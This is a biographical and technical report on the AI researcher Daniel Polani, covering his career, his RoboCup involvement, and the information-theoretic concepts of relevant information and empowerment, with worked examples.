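# Daniel Polani: career and principal works

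## Career from Mainz to Hertfordshire, and RoboCup

Daniel Polani is Professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Hertfordshire in Hatfield, where he heads the Adaptive Systems Research Group. He trained as a physicist in Germany. His main tool is information theory, the mathematics Claude Shannon published in 1948 to work out how much information a telegraph or telephone line can carry. Polani uses it to study how agents (animals, robots and computer programs) perceive and act. He has also long been active in RoboCup, the world championship of robot football, and is a former president of the federation that runs it.

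In his research profile at the University of Hertfordshire, Polani asks whether an artificial system can learn and cope with new situations "without hand-coding all necessary rules". He also asks whether living beings process information on general principles that engineers could borrow instead of inventing a new solution for every task. A robot with one rule per situation gets stuck as soon as it meets a situation its programmer did not foresee, which happens quickly outside the laboratory. To do better, one would want a quantity that can be computed for any agent, whatever its body or task, and that bears on what the agent should do next. Polani hypothesizes that Shannon information provides such a quantity.

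### Information in the perception-action loop

In the perception-action loop, what an agent senses shapes its actions, which then change what it senses next. For example, a cat turns its head towards a noise and sees something new. Polani treats this loop as an exchange of information in Shannon's sense in his abstract for a November 2025 seminar, which appears in ART-AI's *Organisation of the Information Flow in the Perception-Action Loop with Daniel Polani*.

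Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives only about 0.47 bits per toss on average, because most tosses land heads, as expected.

Now take a switch and a lamp with a faulty connection between them. Nine times in ten the lamp matches the switch, and one time in ten it ends up in the opposite state. Someone in the next room sees only the lamp. How much does she learn about the switch? The answer is the mutual information,

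I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where X is the position of the switch and Y the state of the lamp. H(Y) is the average uncertainty about the lamp, in bits, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty left over for someone who already knows the switch. If the switch is up half the time, H(Y) is 1 bit, H(Y|X) is the 0.47 bits of the lopsided coin, and the lamp carries 0.53 bits about the switch. If the switch is up nine times in ten, the figure drops to 0.21 bits. If it is always up, the figure is zero, although the wiring is the same as before.

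So mutual information depends on how people use a channel as well as on the channel. Channel capacity takes the use out of it. It is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve,

C = max I(X;Y), over all input probabilities p(x),

and for this lamp it is 0.53 bits. A lamp that always did the reverse of the switch would have a capacity of one full bit, since an observer could undo the reversal. A lamp with no connection to the switch would have none.

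Polani's two best-known ideas apply these measures to the two halves of the loop. Relevant information concerns what has to pass from the world into an agent's actions, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel from its actions back to its senses. In his profile he calls this work "information bookkeeping", and he hopes engineers can use it to find where a cheap robot can reduce information processing with the least loss, or even to predict which body would suit a given task. Such predictions may be possible because an agent's embodiment (its body, sensors and surroundings) determines which channels exist before the agent has learned anything.

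### From Mainz to Hertfordshire

Polani earned a diploma in physics and a doctorate in natural sciences at the University of Mainz. His University of Hertfordshire profile doesn't include the year of either. The two oldest of the 152 items in Hertfordshire's list of his publications are papers on Kohonen maps from 1992 and 1993, written with Thomas Uthmann, a colleague at Mainz.

A Kohonen map is a neural network whose units sit on a lattice, usually a flat grid. Each unit stores a pattern that represents a typical input. For every new input, the training procedure finds the unit with the closest pattern and shifts the patterns of that unit and its lattice neighbours slightly towards the input. After many rounds, neighbouring units hold similar patterns, and the lattice forms a map of the data. The designer has to choose the lattice beforehand, however, and a flat grid is a poor fit for data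 that lie, say, on a ring. Polani and Uthmann used a genetic algorithm to adapt the lattice, an early attempt to let a general procedure make a choice that designers had made by hand. A genetic algorithm scores a population of candidates, keeps the better ones, and recombines them with small random changes.

The Mainz work soon afterwards included sensing and acting. *A Direct Approach to Robot Soccer Agents* (Polani, Weber and Uthmann, 1999) cites two articles that Polani and Uthmann wrote with Peter Mössinger and René Spalt. The 1995 article presents XRaptor, a simulated multi-agent world for evaluating adaptive control. The 1997 article is about a virtual testbed for the sensorimotor side of agent control.

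Polani also made a research visit to the University of Texas at Austin. It is hard to date because the Hertfordshire list has nothing between 1993 and 2000, not even his RoboCup papers from those years, and its first paper with an Austin co-author, the computer scientist Peter Stone, is from 2011. The dates of his next post, in Lübeck, are nearly as unclear. He worked there with Thomas Martinetz and Jan Kim, and their joint papers start in 2001 with one on an information-theoretic approach to quantifying relevance. Its title is the first on the list to mention information theory, and the concept of relevant information developed from that approach. In 2003 they published on the information content of transcription factor binding sites, the short stretches of DNA to which gene-regulating proteins attach. Kim later followed Polani to England, and the University of Hertfordshire's *Group Members*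 lists him as a principal lecturer in Polani's group.

Polani was at Hertfordshire by 2002, when he started the university's robot football team. The profile doesn't give the dates of his appointment or his chair. As of November 2025, according to ART-AI, he headed the Adaptive Systems Research Group and directed the university's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Research. He co-founded the Guided Self-Organization workshops, which are held every eighteen months and cover self-organising systems and ways of steering them. He also co-organised IMOL 2025, a workshop held in Hatfield from 8 to 10 September on open-ended learning and intrinsic motivation (drives that an agent computes from its own situation, without an external reward).

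Polani led Hertfordshire's part in three projects with money from the European Commission, and the titles of the resulting papers give an idea of each:

- CORBYS (2010 to 2015) was about robots that work closely with people. Its papers cover a robot that follows a person and the prediction of how a walking person's legs will move.
- WiMUST (2015 to 2018) was about underwater sonar carried by groups of autonomous vehicles, for which the Hertfordshire researchers worked on motion planning.
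- socSMCs (2015 to 2019) was about the links between sensing and movement in social settings, for instance when two people tilt or swing something in rhythm together.

Four of Polani's co-authors appear often in the rest of this report. Chrystopher Nehaniv, a professor of mathematical and evolutionary computer science, founded the Adaptive Systems group with Kerstin Dautenhahn, and his joint papers with Polani run from 2004 to 2019. Alexander Klyubin published with Polani and Nehaniv between 2004 and 2008 and was first author of the papers that introduced empowerment. Christoph Salge, now Reader in Artificial Intelligence in Games at Hertfordshire, has written with Polani since 2008, most recently in 2025. Naftali Tishby of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem is known for the information bottleneck, a method for compressing one variable while keeping its information about another. In 2011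 he and Polani co-wrote a long chapter on the information theory of decisions, and another joint paper came out in 2024, after Tishby's death.

Polani's research programme has been steady. In 2004 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv published a paper on the organisation of the information flow in the perception-action loop of evolved agents. Polani's 2025 seminar had the same title without the words "of evolved agents".

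### Robot football

RoboCup began in 1997, the year the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its founders wanted a harder problem than chess, one that needs a body as well as a program. Their goal was for a team of humanoid robots to beat the human world champions at football by 2050.

Polani began taking part in RoboCup at Mainz, in the simulation league, which uses no physical robots. A server program simulates the pitch, and each player is a separate program that receives incomplete and inexact sensor data and sends back commands such as kick, turn and dash. Polani and Uthmann entered a student team called Mainz Rolling Brains in 1998.

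In their 1999 paper on that team, Polani and colleagues explain why tournaments are useful to researchers. Goals are an objective measure of how well an idea works, and a coming match puts ideas under "selection pressure". This pressure favours specialised knowledge of the game over general methods that could be applied to other problems. The Mainz team knowingly chose to specialise, modelling the simulated world as exactly as they could and using learning only for what they could not practically model.

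Each player kept a record of about twenty time steps around the present, with an estimated position for every object and a validity score that fell while the object was out of sight. If the newest sensor data were out of date, the program projected them forward to estimate the current situation. It then used rules that linked situations to actions. The field players had fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. A fuzzy goalkeeper proved inadequate, so the team replaced it with one of a separate design, in which broad rules call up narrower ones.

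For the next tournament, in Stockholm, the team rewrote its code from scratch in just under three months, though most of its fifteen members had only a few hours a week to spare. In *Mainz Rolling Brains*, Polani and Uthmann (2000) report that the team finished fifth, as it had the year before, beating the 1998 champions from Carnegie Mellon University and losing to that university's new team, which won the title. The players could tell each other that they wanted the ball or were about to pass, but the designers made sure that they could still play as a team with communication switched off. Nothing in the 1999 players came from machine learning, which Polani and Uthmann left for future work, so they were largely the kind of system that Polani wants to get away from in his research.

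At Hertfordshire he started again with Bold Hearts, which the University of Hertfordshire describes as the longest continuously active RoboCup team in Britain. It too began in simulation. By its own account in *The Team*, it was in the world's top eight every year from 2009 to 2013, coming second in 2009 and third in 2012. In 2013 it moved to real robots, in the league for child-sized humanoids. It came second in that league in Brazil in 2014 and reached the quarter-finals in Japan in 2017. Polani has kept travelling with the students and is in the team photograph from Eindhoven in 2024.

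Football interests Polani as a test of AI because of its variety. On the university's page about the team, he says the challenge is to get a machine to understand what to do "without painstakingly setting out all possible scenarios" in advance, which is also his research question. The Mainz results are a reason to doubt that football tests this, since a team with hand-written rules can evidently do well. To address this, RoboCup's organisers may change the colour of the ball, the width of the goal or the thickness of the artificial turf from one year to the next, so a robot tuned to last year's pitch performs worse. This pushes teams towards more robust designs but doesn't force them to look for general principles, because they can also just retune their robots.

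Polani also says that research and the team benefit each other, and his publications partly support this. Tobias Jung, a student member of the 1999 Mainz team, wrote a paper with him in 2007 on learning "keepaway", a RoboCup exercise in which one side tries to keep the ball. In 2017 Polani and Marcus Clements tested using empowerment to drive the players in a simple simulated team sport.

Polani also rose through the RoboCup Federation. In the 2000s he sat on its executive committee for the simulation league, and he later became its president, for at most about two years between August 2017 and August 2019. Itsuki Noda was still president at the end of July 2017, during the championship in Nagoya, according to SpaceWar's *Watch out Messi here come the footballers at RoboCup*. Visser (2018) interviewed Polani as president in *Robots in Committees*, and a November 2018 notice, the RoboCup Federation's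 *RoboCup in Bleacher Report* (2018), lists him as president and Peter Stone as president-elect. Stone had taken over by 28 August 2019, according to the federation's *theScore* (2019), published that day. Polani has remained on the board of trustees.

While Polani was president, the sports journalist Jones (2018) interviewed him for *How Close Are We to Having Robots as Managers* and asked about a prediction by Arsène Wenger, the former Arsenal manager, that robots would one day manage football teams. Jones also interviewed Stone, who thought a robot coach would be easier to build than a robot player, because choosing tactics and substitutions is closer to what machines can do than moving like Lionel Messi. Polani had no doubt that computers could help with decisions, but he argued that Pep Guardiola needs the best players because only they can carry out such meticulous plans, and that a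 computer with a good strategy would have the same trouble with ordinary players. Their views don't really contradict each other, since Stone was discussing how hard a robot coach would be to build and Polani how much it would achieve.

Polani also wrote about people and robots on one pitch in a long paper with eighteen co-authors from across RoboCup. In *The human in the loop Perspectives and challenges for RoboCup 2050*, Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2024) use the competition as a yardstick for the state of robotics, review current approaches to the open problems, and set out a path towards robots that play "against and with humans" by 2050. Playing with humans adds a good deal to the original goal. Alessandra Rossi, who came to Hertfordshire as a doctoral student in 2016 and later led Bold Hearts, explains in AIhub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026) that a robot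 footballer has to respond to the referee's whistle, follow the coach, and understand team-mates who speak or only gesture.

In August 2025, Polani called the 2050 goal "a real possibility" in the University of Hertfordshire's *Herts students test the boundaries of artificial intelligence at robot football competition*. He said that year's tournament had shifted towards "hardware dominance", so that the better machine counted for more, and announced that his team would build its own humanoid within eighteen months. The adult-size robots at the tournament played three a side. Rossi took part in a match between people and the winning humanoid team, which the people won, although she found the robots surprisingly fast.

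The federation then decided to concentrate on humanoids and to merge the child-size league, where Bold Hearts had played, with the league in which every team uses the same robot. On 5 July 2026, in Incheon, South Korea, two full teams of humanoids met for the first time, and B-Human from Bremen beat HTWK Robots from Leipzig 4–0. The RoboCup Federation's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) calls it a full match, but it lasted only one half, according to the German research centre DFKI, a partner in B-Human. Both teams used robots from Booster Robotics, so better hardware is unlikely to explain the score. DFKI attributes it partly to B-Human's passing.

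That is a large advance on three a side a year earlier, but still far short of ninety minutes against a World Cup winner. The two teams had finished first and second in the middle of three size classes. According to Smith (2026), in *#RoboCup2026*, Chinese, German and French teams took all nine podium places across the three classes, so no British team reached the podium. Polani's own group is building a robot that, by his timetable, should be ready in early 2027.

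## Relevant information: how much an agent must know to act well

Shannon's measure counts bits of information regardless of their use. A driver at a junction sees the colour of the traffic light and the colour of the car beside her. A bit about either counts the same, although only the light affects what she should do. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach for the Quantification of Relevance* (2001), Polani, Martinetz and Kim set out to measure the information that matters to an agent.

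In their 2011 chapter *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, Tishby and Polani trace the idea of relevant information to Tishby's information bottleneck, a method that compresses data while keeping it informative about a chosen variable. Polani and his co-authors chose the agent's actions as that variable, so information about the world is relevant to the extent that the agent needs it to pick good actions.

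Let S be the state of the world and A the action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The relevant information for a required reward r is

min I(S;A), over all policies π(a|s) with expected reward of at least r.

The mutual information I(S;A) is the number of bits the action reveals about the state. An action can't reveal more about the world than the agent has sensed, so the agent must sense at least as many bits as the minimum I(S;A) needed to act well.

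### A worked example

A mouse at a fork can go left or right, and the world is in one of four equally likely states. Knowing the state exactly would take 2 bits. Suppose first that the food is on the left in states 1 and 2 and on the right in states 3 and 4. A mouse that always finds it goes left half the time, so H(A) is 1 bit. The state settles the action completely, so H(A|S) is zero and

I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

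The other bit, which would separate state 1 from 2 and state 3 from 4, is useless to the mouse.

Now suppose that the food is only on the left in state 1, only on the right in state 2, and on both sides in states 3 and 4. The mouse can toss a coin in states 3 and 4 and still eat every time. It goes left half the time overall, so H(A) is again 1 bit, but now the state leaves some uncertainty about the action:

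H(A|S) = ¼·0 + ¼·0 + ¼·1 + ¼·1 = 0.5 bits,

I(S;A) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits.

A mouse that always went left in states 3 and 4 would use 0.81 bits, and one that always went left in state 3 and right in state 4 would use 1 bit. No policy that always finds the food uses less than 0.5 bits. Mutual information is convex in the policy, so a mixture of two policies never uses more information than the average of the two. Any successful policy has a mirror image, with left and right exchanged and states 1 and 2 exchanged, that uses the same amount of information. An equal mixture of the two is the coin-tossing policy, which uses 0.5 bits, so the original policy must use at least that much.

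A mouse that settles for finding the food less often needs less information. In the first example, finding it nine times in ten takes 0.53 bits and three times in four takes only 0.19, so the last few successes require the most information. In the second, a mouse that always goes left eats three times in four and needs no information.

Relevant information is the number of bits an agent needs to reach a given level of reward. It is easily confused with the "value of information", an older quantity in decision theory that Ronald Howard described in 1966, which is how much more reward an agent can get by knowing some fact.

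### Sequences of decisions

In 2001, and again in a 2006 paper with Nehaniv, Polani and his co-authors measured the information an agent needs for one decision at a time. But one decision can make later ones easier or harder. In *Look-Ahead Relevant Information* (2011), van Dijk and Polani studied how an agent's present decisions can reduce the sensory information it has to process later. Tishby and Polani measured the information over the agent's whole future.

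They worked with Markov decision processes, the standard model of planning. In state s the agent takes action a, the world moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a), and the agent receives a reward R. Q(s,a) is the total reward the agent can expect from taking a in s and then following its policy. Richard Bellman's equation computes this total recursively, as the expected next reward plus the expected total from the next state.

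Against Q, Tishby and Polani set a quantity they call information-to-go. It compares the probabilities of the agent's actual future with those of a much simpler forecast, in which every future state and action is an independent draw. The more the real future departs from the forecast, the more information the agent and the world have to process to bring it about. Each step adds two terms:

log [p(s′|s,a) / p̂(s′)] + log [π(a′|s′) / π̂(a′)],

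where p̂ and π̂ are the forecast's probabilities for states and actions. The term with p measures how sharply the action determined where the agent ended up. The term with π measures how far the agent's next choice departs from its usual mix of actions, and its average over the forecast's states is the I(S;A) of the mouse example.

Information-to-go minus β times Q gives the free energy F, a name borrowed from physics. The number β is the exchange rate between information and reward. The best policy makes F as small as possible, and F obeys an equation of Bellman's kind,

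F(s,a) = E{ log [p(s′|s,a) / p̂(s′)] − βR + log [π(a′|s′) / π̂(a′)] + F(s′,a′) },

where E is the average over what may happen next. The policy that minimises it satisfies

π(a|s) = π̂(a) exp(−F(s,a)) / Z(s), with π̂(a) = Σ π(a|s) p̂(s) summed over states.

Z(s) only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the agent starts from its usual mix of actions and shifts probability towards those with low free energy. The logarithms here are natural, which changes only the unit.

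These equations are circular, since F depends on the policy and the policy on F. Tishby and Polani start with some policy, average it over the states to get π̂, compute F, derive a new policy from F, and repeat until nothing changes. The procedure combines Bellman's method with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which engineers use to compute channel capacities. In their runs it settled on a single policy for every finite β, but they had no proof that it always would.

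Tishby and Polani tested the method on a maze in which an agent starts in the lower left corner and has to reach a target in the upper right. Each step earns a reward of −1 until the agent arrives, and rewards are zero after that, so the total reward is minus the number of steps. When β is close to zero, the agent processes very little information and wanders almost at random, but it still arrives eventually. As β rises, the routes become shorter and the policy more exact. In the limit, the agent takes a shortest route. If there are several, it takes the one that needs the least information, whereas an ordinary planning algorithm would accept any of them. The maze is only a demonstration, and Tishby and Polani said explicitly that they weren't trying to outdo the best learning algorithms.

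### Distance for an agent with limited information

Information-to-go is an odd measure of an agent's effort because it also includes the information that the world processes in responding. In *A space of goals*, Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021) dropped that part and kept only the information the agent processes in making decisions. They also changed the forecast, weighting each state by how often the agent is in it on the way to its goal instead of weighting all states equally. They then asked how far apart two places are when distance counts both the information the agent processes in deciding and the steps it walks.

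Their simplest world is a five-by-five grid in which the agent moves up, down, left or right, with a penalty of 1 per step. Each corner is four steps from the centre. When the agent puts nearly all the weight on speed, however, it needs 5.42 bits of information for its decisions to get from a corner to the centre, but only 1.42 to get from the centre to a corner. The difference comes from the walls, and it shows how embodiment can reduce the information an agent needs. An agent heading for a corner can keep pushing in roughly the right direction because the walls stop it from overshooting, whereas one heading for the centre has to stop at exactly the right square.

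On a larger grid of eleven by eleven squares, with diagonal moves allowed, Archer and colleagues drew maps in which distance combines the number of steps with the information needed to choose them. When information has little weight, the map is a flat grid. As its weight increases, the corners move towards each other, until the grid looks like a mesh wrapped around a ball. This result depends on walls being harmless, and the corners would move apart if bumping into one carried a real penalty.

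A detour can also reduce free energy. In one example, an agent in the corner of a seven-by-seven grid has to reach the square next to it, and using information is penalised very heavily. The penalty leads the agent to use nearly the same mix of moves in every square, and that mix suits most of the grid but not the corner. The agent has about a 1.6% chance per step of making the one right move, so it mostly bumps into the edge. The free energy of this direct route is 73.9. If the agent first heads for the square diagonally inwards and then switches to a second policy to reach the goal, the total is 10.92, which is 85% lower.

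In ordinary geometry a detour can't be shorter than the direct route, so these costs aren't distances in the strict sense. Archer and colleagues acknowledge that part of the saving arises because their calculation leaves out the information the agent needs to remember which of its two policies it is following. They expect that adding a suitable cost for switching policies would restore a looser version of the rule. Still, mountaineers do something similar in fog. They deliberately aim to one side of their destination, walk until they meet a fence, and follow it the rest of the way. Archer and colleagues proposed an experiment in which people would estimate distances in a virtual maze, to see whether their estimates are distorted in the same way, but hadn't yet run it.

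In the grid, the agent saves information by using the walls. In *Towards Information Theory-Based Discovery of Equivariances*, Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023) suspect that every such saving exploits some structure in the world, and they prove a version of this for symmetries. For example, the faulty lamp that matches its switch nine times in ten behaves the same if we exchange both "up" with "down" and "on" with "off". A record of only whether lamp and switch match is unaffected by the exchange, but if the switch is up half the time, it keeps all 0.53 bits of mutual information between the two. Charvin and colleagues show that the symmetries of a channel are exactly the exchanges that the best such compression hides. Their proof requires some choice of inputs that makes all outputs equally likely, which many noisy channels don't allow, and they had not yet built an algorithm that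 finds symmetries this way.

### Do organisms economise on information?

Polani believes that this mathematics describes living agents as well as imaginary ones. In *Information: currency of life?* (2009), he names two of biology's few universal principles: the genetic code, and ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. He suggests that a large class of principles based on Shannon information may also be universal. He reasons that if sensing and processing take a lot of resources, selection should favour animals that reach a given level of performance with fewer bits, or that give up a little performance to use far fewer bits.

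Tishby and Polani draw their biological evidence for this view largely from studies of nervous systems. The neurobiologist Simon Laughlin has treated energy as a constraint on how animals code and process what they sense. Brenner, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck found that neurons that rescale their responses to suit the current range of signals transmit as much information as they can. Tishby and Polani infer that sense organs should evolve to pick up only the information that helps an animal act.

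No agent, whether a bacterium or a robot, can reach a given reward with less than the relevant information, because that follows from the definition. The claim that animals operate close to this minimum is empirical, and the evidence for it is weaker. Processing information takes a lot of energy, but an animal spends that energy on cells and signals, and the amount it uses per bit depends on how its body handles the bit. In the second mouse example, a detector that reports "state 1", "state 2" or "neither" passes on 1.5 bits, three times the minimum, and might well take less energy to grow than one that passes on exactly 0.5.

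Tishby and Polani acknowledge two further difficulties. Shannon's coding theorems apply to long runs of messages, but an animal's task may be short. One remedy they suggest is to treat many decisions as sharing the same processing capacity, but they left the details for later. Their hypothesis also assumes that someone can specify a suitable reward for the organism, and a biologist who chooses the reward after watching the behaviour can make many kinds of behaviour look economical in their use of information.

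Other critics object to any talk of information in biology. *Is information essential for life?* (2008), a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, replies to William Bialek's argument that organisms need to store a minimum of information to be alive. It objects that information has become "the new magical substance of the age". Another post on the blog argues that information isn't a cause of anything, only an abstraction people use when they can't yet describe the mechanism. John Maynard Smith's distinction, discussed in *The Role of Information in Evolutionary Biology*, is more precise. A cloud provides information about rain but doesn't have its shape for that reason, whereas a weather forecast has its form because it conveys information.

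Neither objection seriously weakens relevant information as a measure. I(S;A) is a statistical relation like the cloud's, and a limit on performance doesn't have to be a cause. The objections do count against calling information a currency, since organisms consume ATP but don't literally consume bits. Polani was cautious in 2009, calling his article a position paper and writing that informational principles "may" complement the known ones. By July 2020, in a seminar abstract in World Wide's *Topic*, he described information as a central resource for organisms, "akin in importance to energy".

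His group has since studied a related question in people. *Skilled motor control of an inverted pendulum implies low entropy of states* (Catenacci Volpi, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) examines whether skill consists of routine, with the same situation always triggering the same action, or of varying actions to keep the result steady. In the experiment, 36 students and staff at Hertfordshire tried to swing a simulated pendulum upright and keep it there, using two keys that pushed it in opposite directions. Each person had eight two-minute trials, with pendulums from 0.2 to 0.9 metres long. The shorter ones swing faster and are harder to balance.

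Players who balanced better took the pendulum through a narrower range of states (a rank correlation of −0.982 between performance and the entropy of states). Their actions in a given state were also more varied (0.944), and both patterns held at every pendulum length. The finding about states is almost inevitable, because a balanced pendulum stays in one small region and the score rewarded keeping it there. The finding about actions is more interesting, and hard to reconcile with the idea that people limit the information they use. In a supplementary simulation, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues used the relevant-information method to compute policies for the same task. At high skill those policies were routines with little variety in their actions, the opposite of how the skilled players behaved.

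Imperfect eyesight may explain why the players' actions became more varied as their performance improved. When the researchers gave simulated controllers exact readings of the pendulum, the variety of actions fell at the highest levels of performance. With moderate errors in the readings, variety and performance rose together (correlation 0.908), almost as closely as they did in people. It is therefore unclear whether the players were using as little information as their noisy senses allowed or not limiting their use of information at all. Finding out would require measuring how inexactly each player sees the pendulum, then comparing their play with the policy that achieves the same performance using the least information, given that eyesight.

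## Empowerment: measuring an agent's influence on what it senses

Relevant information can be calculated only after someone has chosen a reward, and designers usually have to choose a new one for every robot and task. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single function that would suit any agent and that the agent could compute from its immediate surroundings.

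Polani and his colleagues drew on examples from animals, people and board games in which an agent gains more options. Status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money lets a person do more things. In Othello, keeping as many legal moves available as possible is a good rule, other things being equal.

Klyubin and colleagues counted only the influence that an agent can sense, because an agent with a hundred actions whose results all look the same to it has no control over its world. They treated the agent's actions as the input to a channel and its later sensor reading as the output, and called the channel's capacity empowerment.

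### Definition and a worked example

Suppose an agent carries out n actions in a row and then reads its sensor. Let A be the whole sequence of actions and S the reading. The agent's n-step empowerment is

E = max I(A;S), over all probability distributions p(a) of n-step action sequences.

The number n is the horizon. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) illustrates why the maximum matters with an agent that has 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one outcome and the last to another. If the agent chose all 100 equally often, it would nearly always get the first outcome, and the mutual information would be 0.08 bits. If it chose the last action half the time, the mutual information would be 1 bit, the correct value for two distinguishable outcomes.

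Empowerment measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it does. Someone sitting still in the middle of a room has as much empowerment as someone there who is about to walk across it. The action probabilities that achieve the maximum are used only to measure the channel, and the agent needn't act on them. The standard definition is "open-loop", meaning the agent chooses the whole sequence of actions in advance and doesn't react to what it senses along the way.

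A simple case is an agent on a grid of squares. It has five actions (four moves and staying put), its moves never fail, and its sensor reads its position. Each action sequence leads to one square, so H(S|A) is zero and I(A;S) equals H(S). H(S) is largest when the agent is equally likely to end up on any square it can reach, so if it can reach N squares, its empowerment is log₂ N.

In the open, the agent can reach 5 squares in one step, which gives 2.32 bits. Two steps allow 25 sequences, but many of them end on the same square (left then right has the same result as staying put twice), so the agent can reach only 13 squares, or 3.70 bits. In a corner, two of the four moves run into a wall and leave the agent where it was, so it can reach only 3 squares in one step (1.58 bits) and 6 in two (2.58 bits).

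Noise lowers empowerment because different actions can lead to the same outcome. Someone who works the switch of the faulty lamp and can see the lamp has a one-step empowerment of 0.53 bits instead of 1. Jung and colleagues describe empowerment as the logarithm of the *effective* number of outcomes, which for this switch is about 1.4.

### How an agent uses empowerment

Empowerment gives every state a value, but it is not itself a rule for choosing actions. Under the usual "greedy" rule, the agent predicts where each available action would take it, computes the empowerment there, and picks the action with the highest value. If an action could lead to several states, the agent averages their empowerment.

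With a horizon of two steps, the agent in the corner of a large room could reach 6 squares. From either neighbouring square it could reach 8, so it moves to one of those. Its next three moves take it to squares from which it could reach 11, 12 and then 13. It is then two squares from each of the walls that meet at the corner, and no neighbouring square is better. It has no reason to go on to the middle of the room, because no two-step path from there hits a wall.

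Klyubin and colleagues measured empowerment on an endless grid containing a box, with a horizon of five steps. Without the box, the agent can reach 61 squares from any position, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. A fixed box blocks some routes and lowers this to as little as 5.86 bits nearby. If the agent can push the box and sense its position, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, since two routes to the same square may leave the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but not sense it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box.

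In a maze of ten by ten squares, ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and it was generally higher on squares with a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze. Klyubin and colleagues found this encouraging because average distance depends on the whole maze, while empowerment depends only on what lies within ten steps. But 6.41 bits means that the agent can reach 85 of the 100 squares, so ten steps from a well-placed square are enough to reach most of this maze.

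### Evolving a body, balancing a pole

An agent can also raise its empowerment by changing its body. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv placed an agent on a grid with a signal source at the centre. Its sensor had up to 20 sampling points and reported which point received the strongest signal. A genetic algorithm added and removed points, favouring sensors that gave high four-step empowerment, with a small penalty for each point.

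At the source, the best sensor gave 4.32 bits, the most that 20 readings can carry. For an agent 20 squares east and 20 north of the source, the best sensor gave 2.81 bits. Near the source, the best layout was a cluster of points that roughly located the agent, while far away it was an arc that gave only the agent's bearing. When Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) moved the agent outwards one square at a time in *Keep Your Options Open*, the best layout switched from cluster to arc at about 12 squares.

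Klyubin and colleagues also fixed the sensor and evolved the actions instead, and found that many different sets of actions did equally well. They suggest this is because an agent can choose its actions freely but must take information from the world in whatever form it comes.

They also hypothesised that natural evolution adapts sensors and actions in this way. The experiments can't show that, because the algorithm selected for empowerment itself. In their introduction *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) propose a better test, which is to evolve agents for some other purpose and see whether their empowerment also rises.

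The 2008 paper also applied empowerment to a standard problem in control engineering, balancing a pole hinged to a cart. The agent could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons, and its sensor read the angle of the pole. Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment over the 1,024 possible sequences of ten pushes, each lasting 0.06 seconds. If the pole leaned too far, no sequence could stop it from falling, and empowerment was zero. Empowerment was high near the upright position, and an agent following the greedy rule balanced the pole without being programmed with balancing as a goal.

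A pole leaning to one side but already swinging back scored up to 0.07 bits higher than the upright pole. The agent couldn't reach those states by its own actions, however, so the greedy rule kept the pole upright.

The paper's only experiment with a physical robot used a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, which lay on a desk and tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds. An infrared sensor in the head measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. The researchers sometimes put a book there, which changed how tilting the head affected the reading. They searched for a two-state memory that used only the robot's own actions and readings and raised its empowerment as much as possible. Where knowing whether the book was there would have raised empowerment noticeably, the best memories tended to achieve nearly the same gain, so the robot had in effect acquired a book detector without being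 told about the book.

### Continuous worlds

Unlike a grid, which has a finite number of squares, a pendulum can be at any angle. Without noise, an agent that could read the angle exactly would get a different reading from almost every sequence of actions, so empowerment would be at its maximum everywhere. Jung and colleagues therefore add random noise to each outcome, so that two sequences count as different only if their results are far enough apart.

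They use a few fixed strengths of push, list every sequence of them, and draw 200 random outcomes for each sequence. They begin by giving all the sequences equal probability. For each sequence a, they then compute how distinctive its outcomes x′ are,

d(a) = average of log [p(x′|a) / p(x′)],

where p(x′) is the probability of the outcome under the current mix of sequences. They multiply the probability of each sequence by exp(d(a)), rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1, and repeat until the result settles. Sequences with distinctive outcomes gain probability and redundant ones lose it. This is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm with random sampling in place of an integral that has no exact solution.

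They tested the method on three simulated control tasks, with no reward for any of them:

- **Pendulum.** The motor was too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the agent had to swing it back and forth first. With a horizon of three actions, the agent swung it up and kept it there, almost as efficiently as a controller designed for the task.
- **Bicycle.** The agent could lean or turn the handlebars, again with a horizon of three actions. It kept the bicycle upright for the full 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions, and in many of the cases where it failed, a fall was physically unavoidable.
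- **Acrobot.** This is a two-part arm that hangs from a bar, like a gymnast who can bend only at the hips. With a horizon of five actions, the agent swung it up into a handstand and held it there.

The acrobot result is less impressive than it looks because the agent didn't have to discover how to balance. Two of its three actions were simple pushes, but the third was a balancing controller that the researchers had designed for the handstand. The controller works only very close to that position, so the agent still had to get there and choose to use it.

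### Computing cost, horizon and the world model

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With five possible actions at each step, there are nearly ten million sequences of ten steps. The method that Jung and colleagues used compares every sequence with every other, and Salge and colleagues note that it was too slow to run on a robot in real time.

There are two main ways to reduce the cost. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv keep only the few sequences that contribute most to empowerment and extend those, which according to Jung and colleagues lengthens the horizon more than tenfold for similar effort. Salge and colleagues instead treat the effect of actions as approximately linear, with normally distributed noise. Empowerment is then

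E = max Σ ½ log(1 + σᵢPᵢ), over all ways of dividing a total power P into parts Pᵢ.

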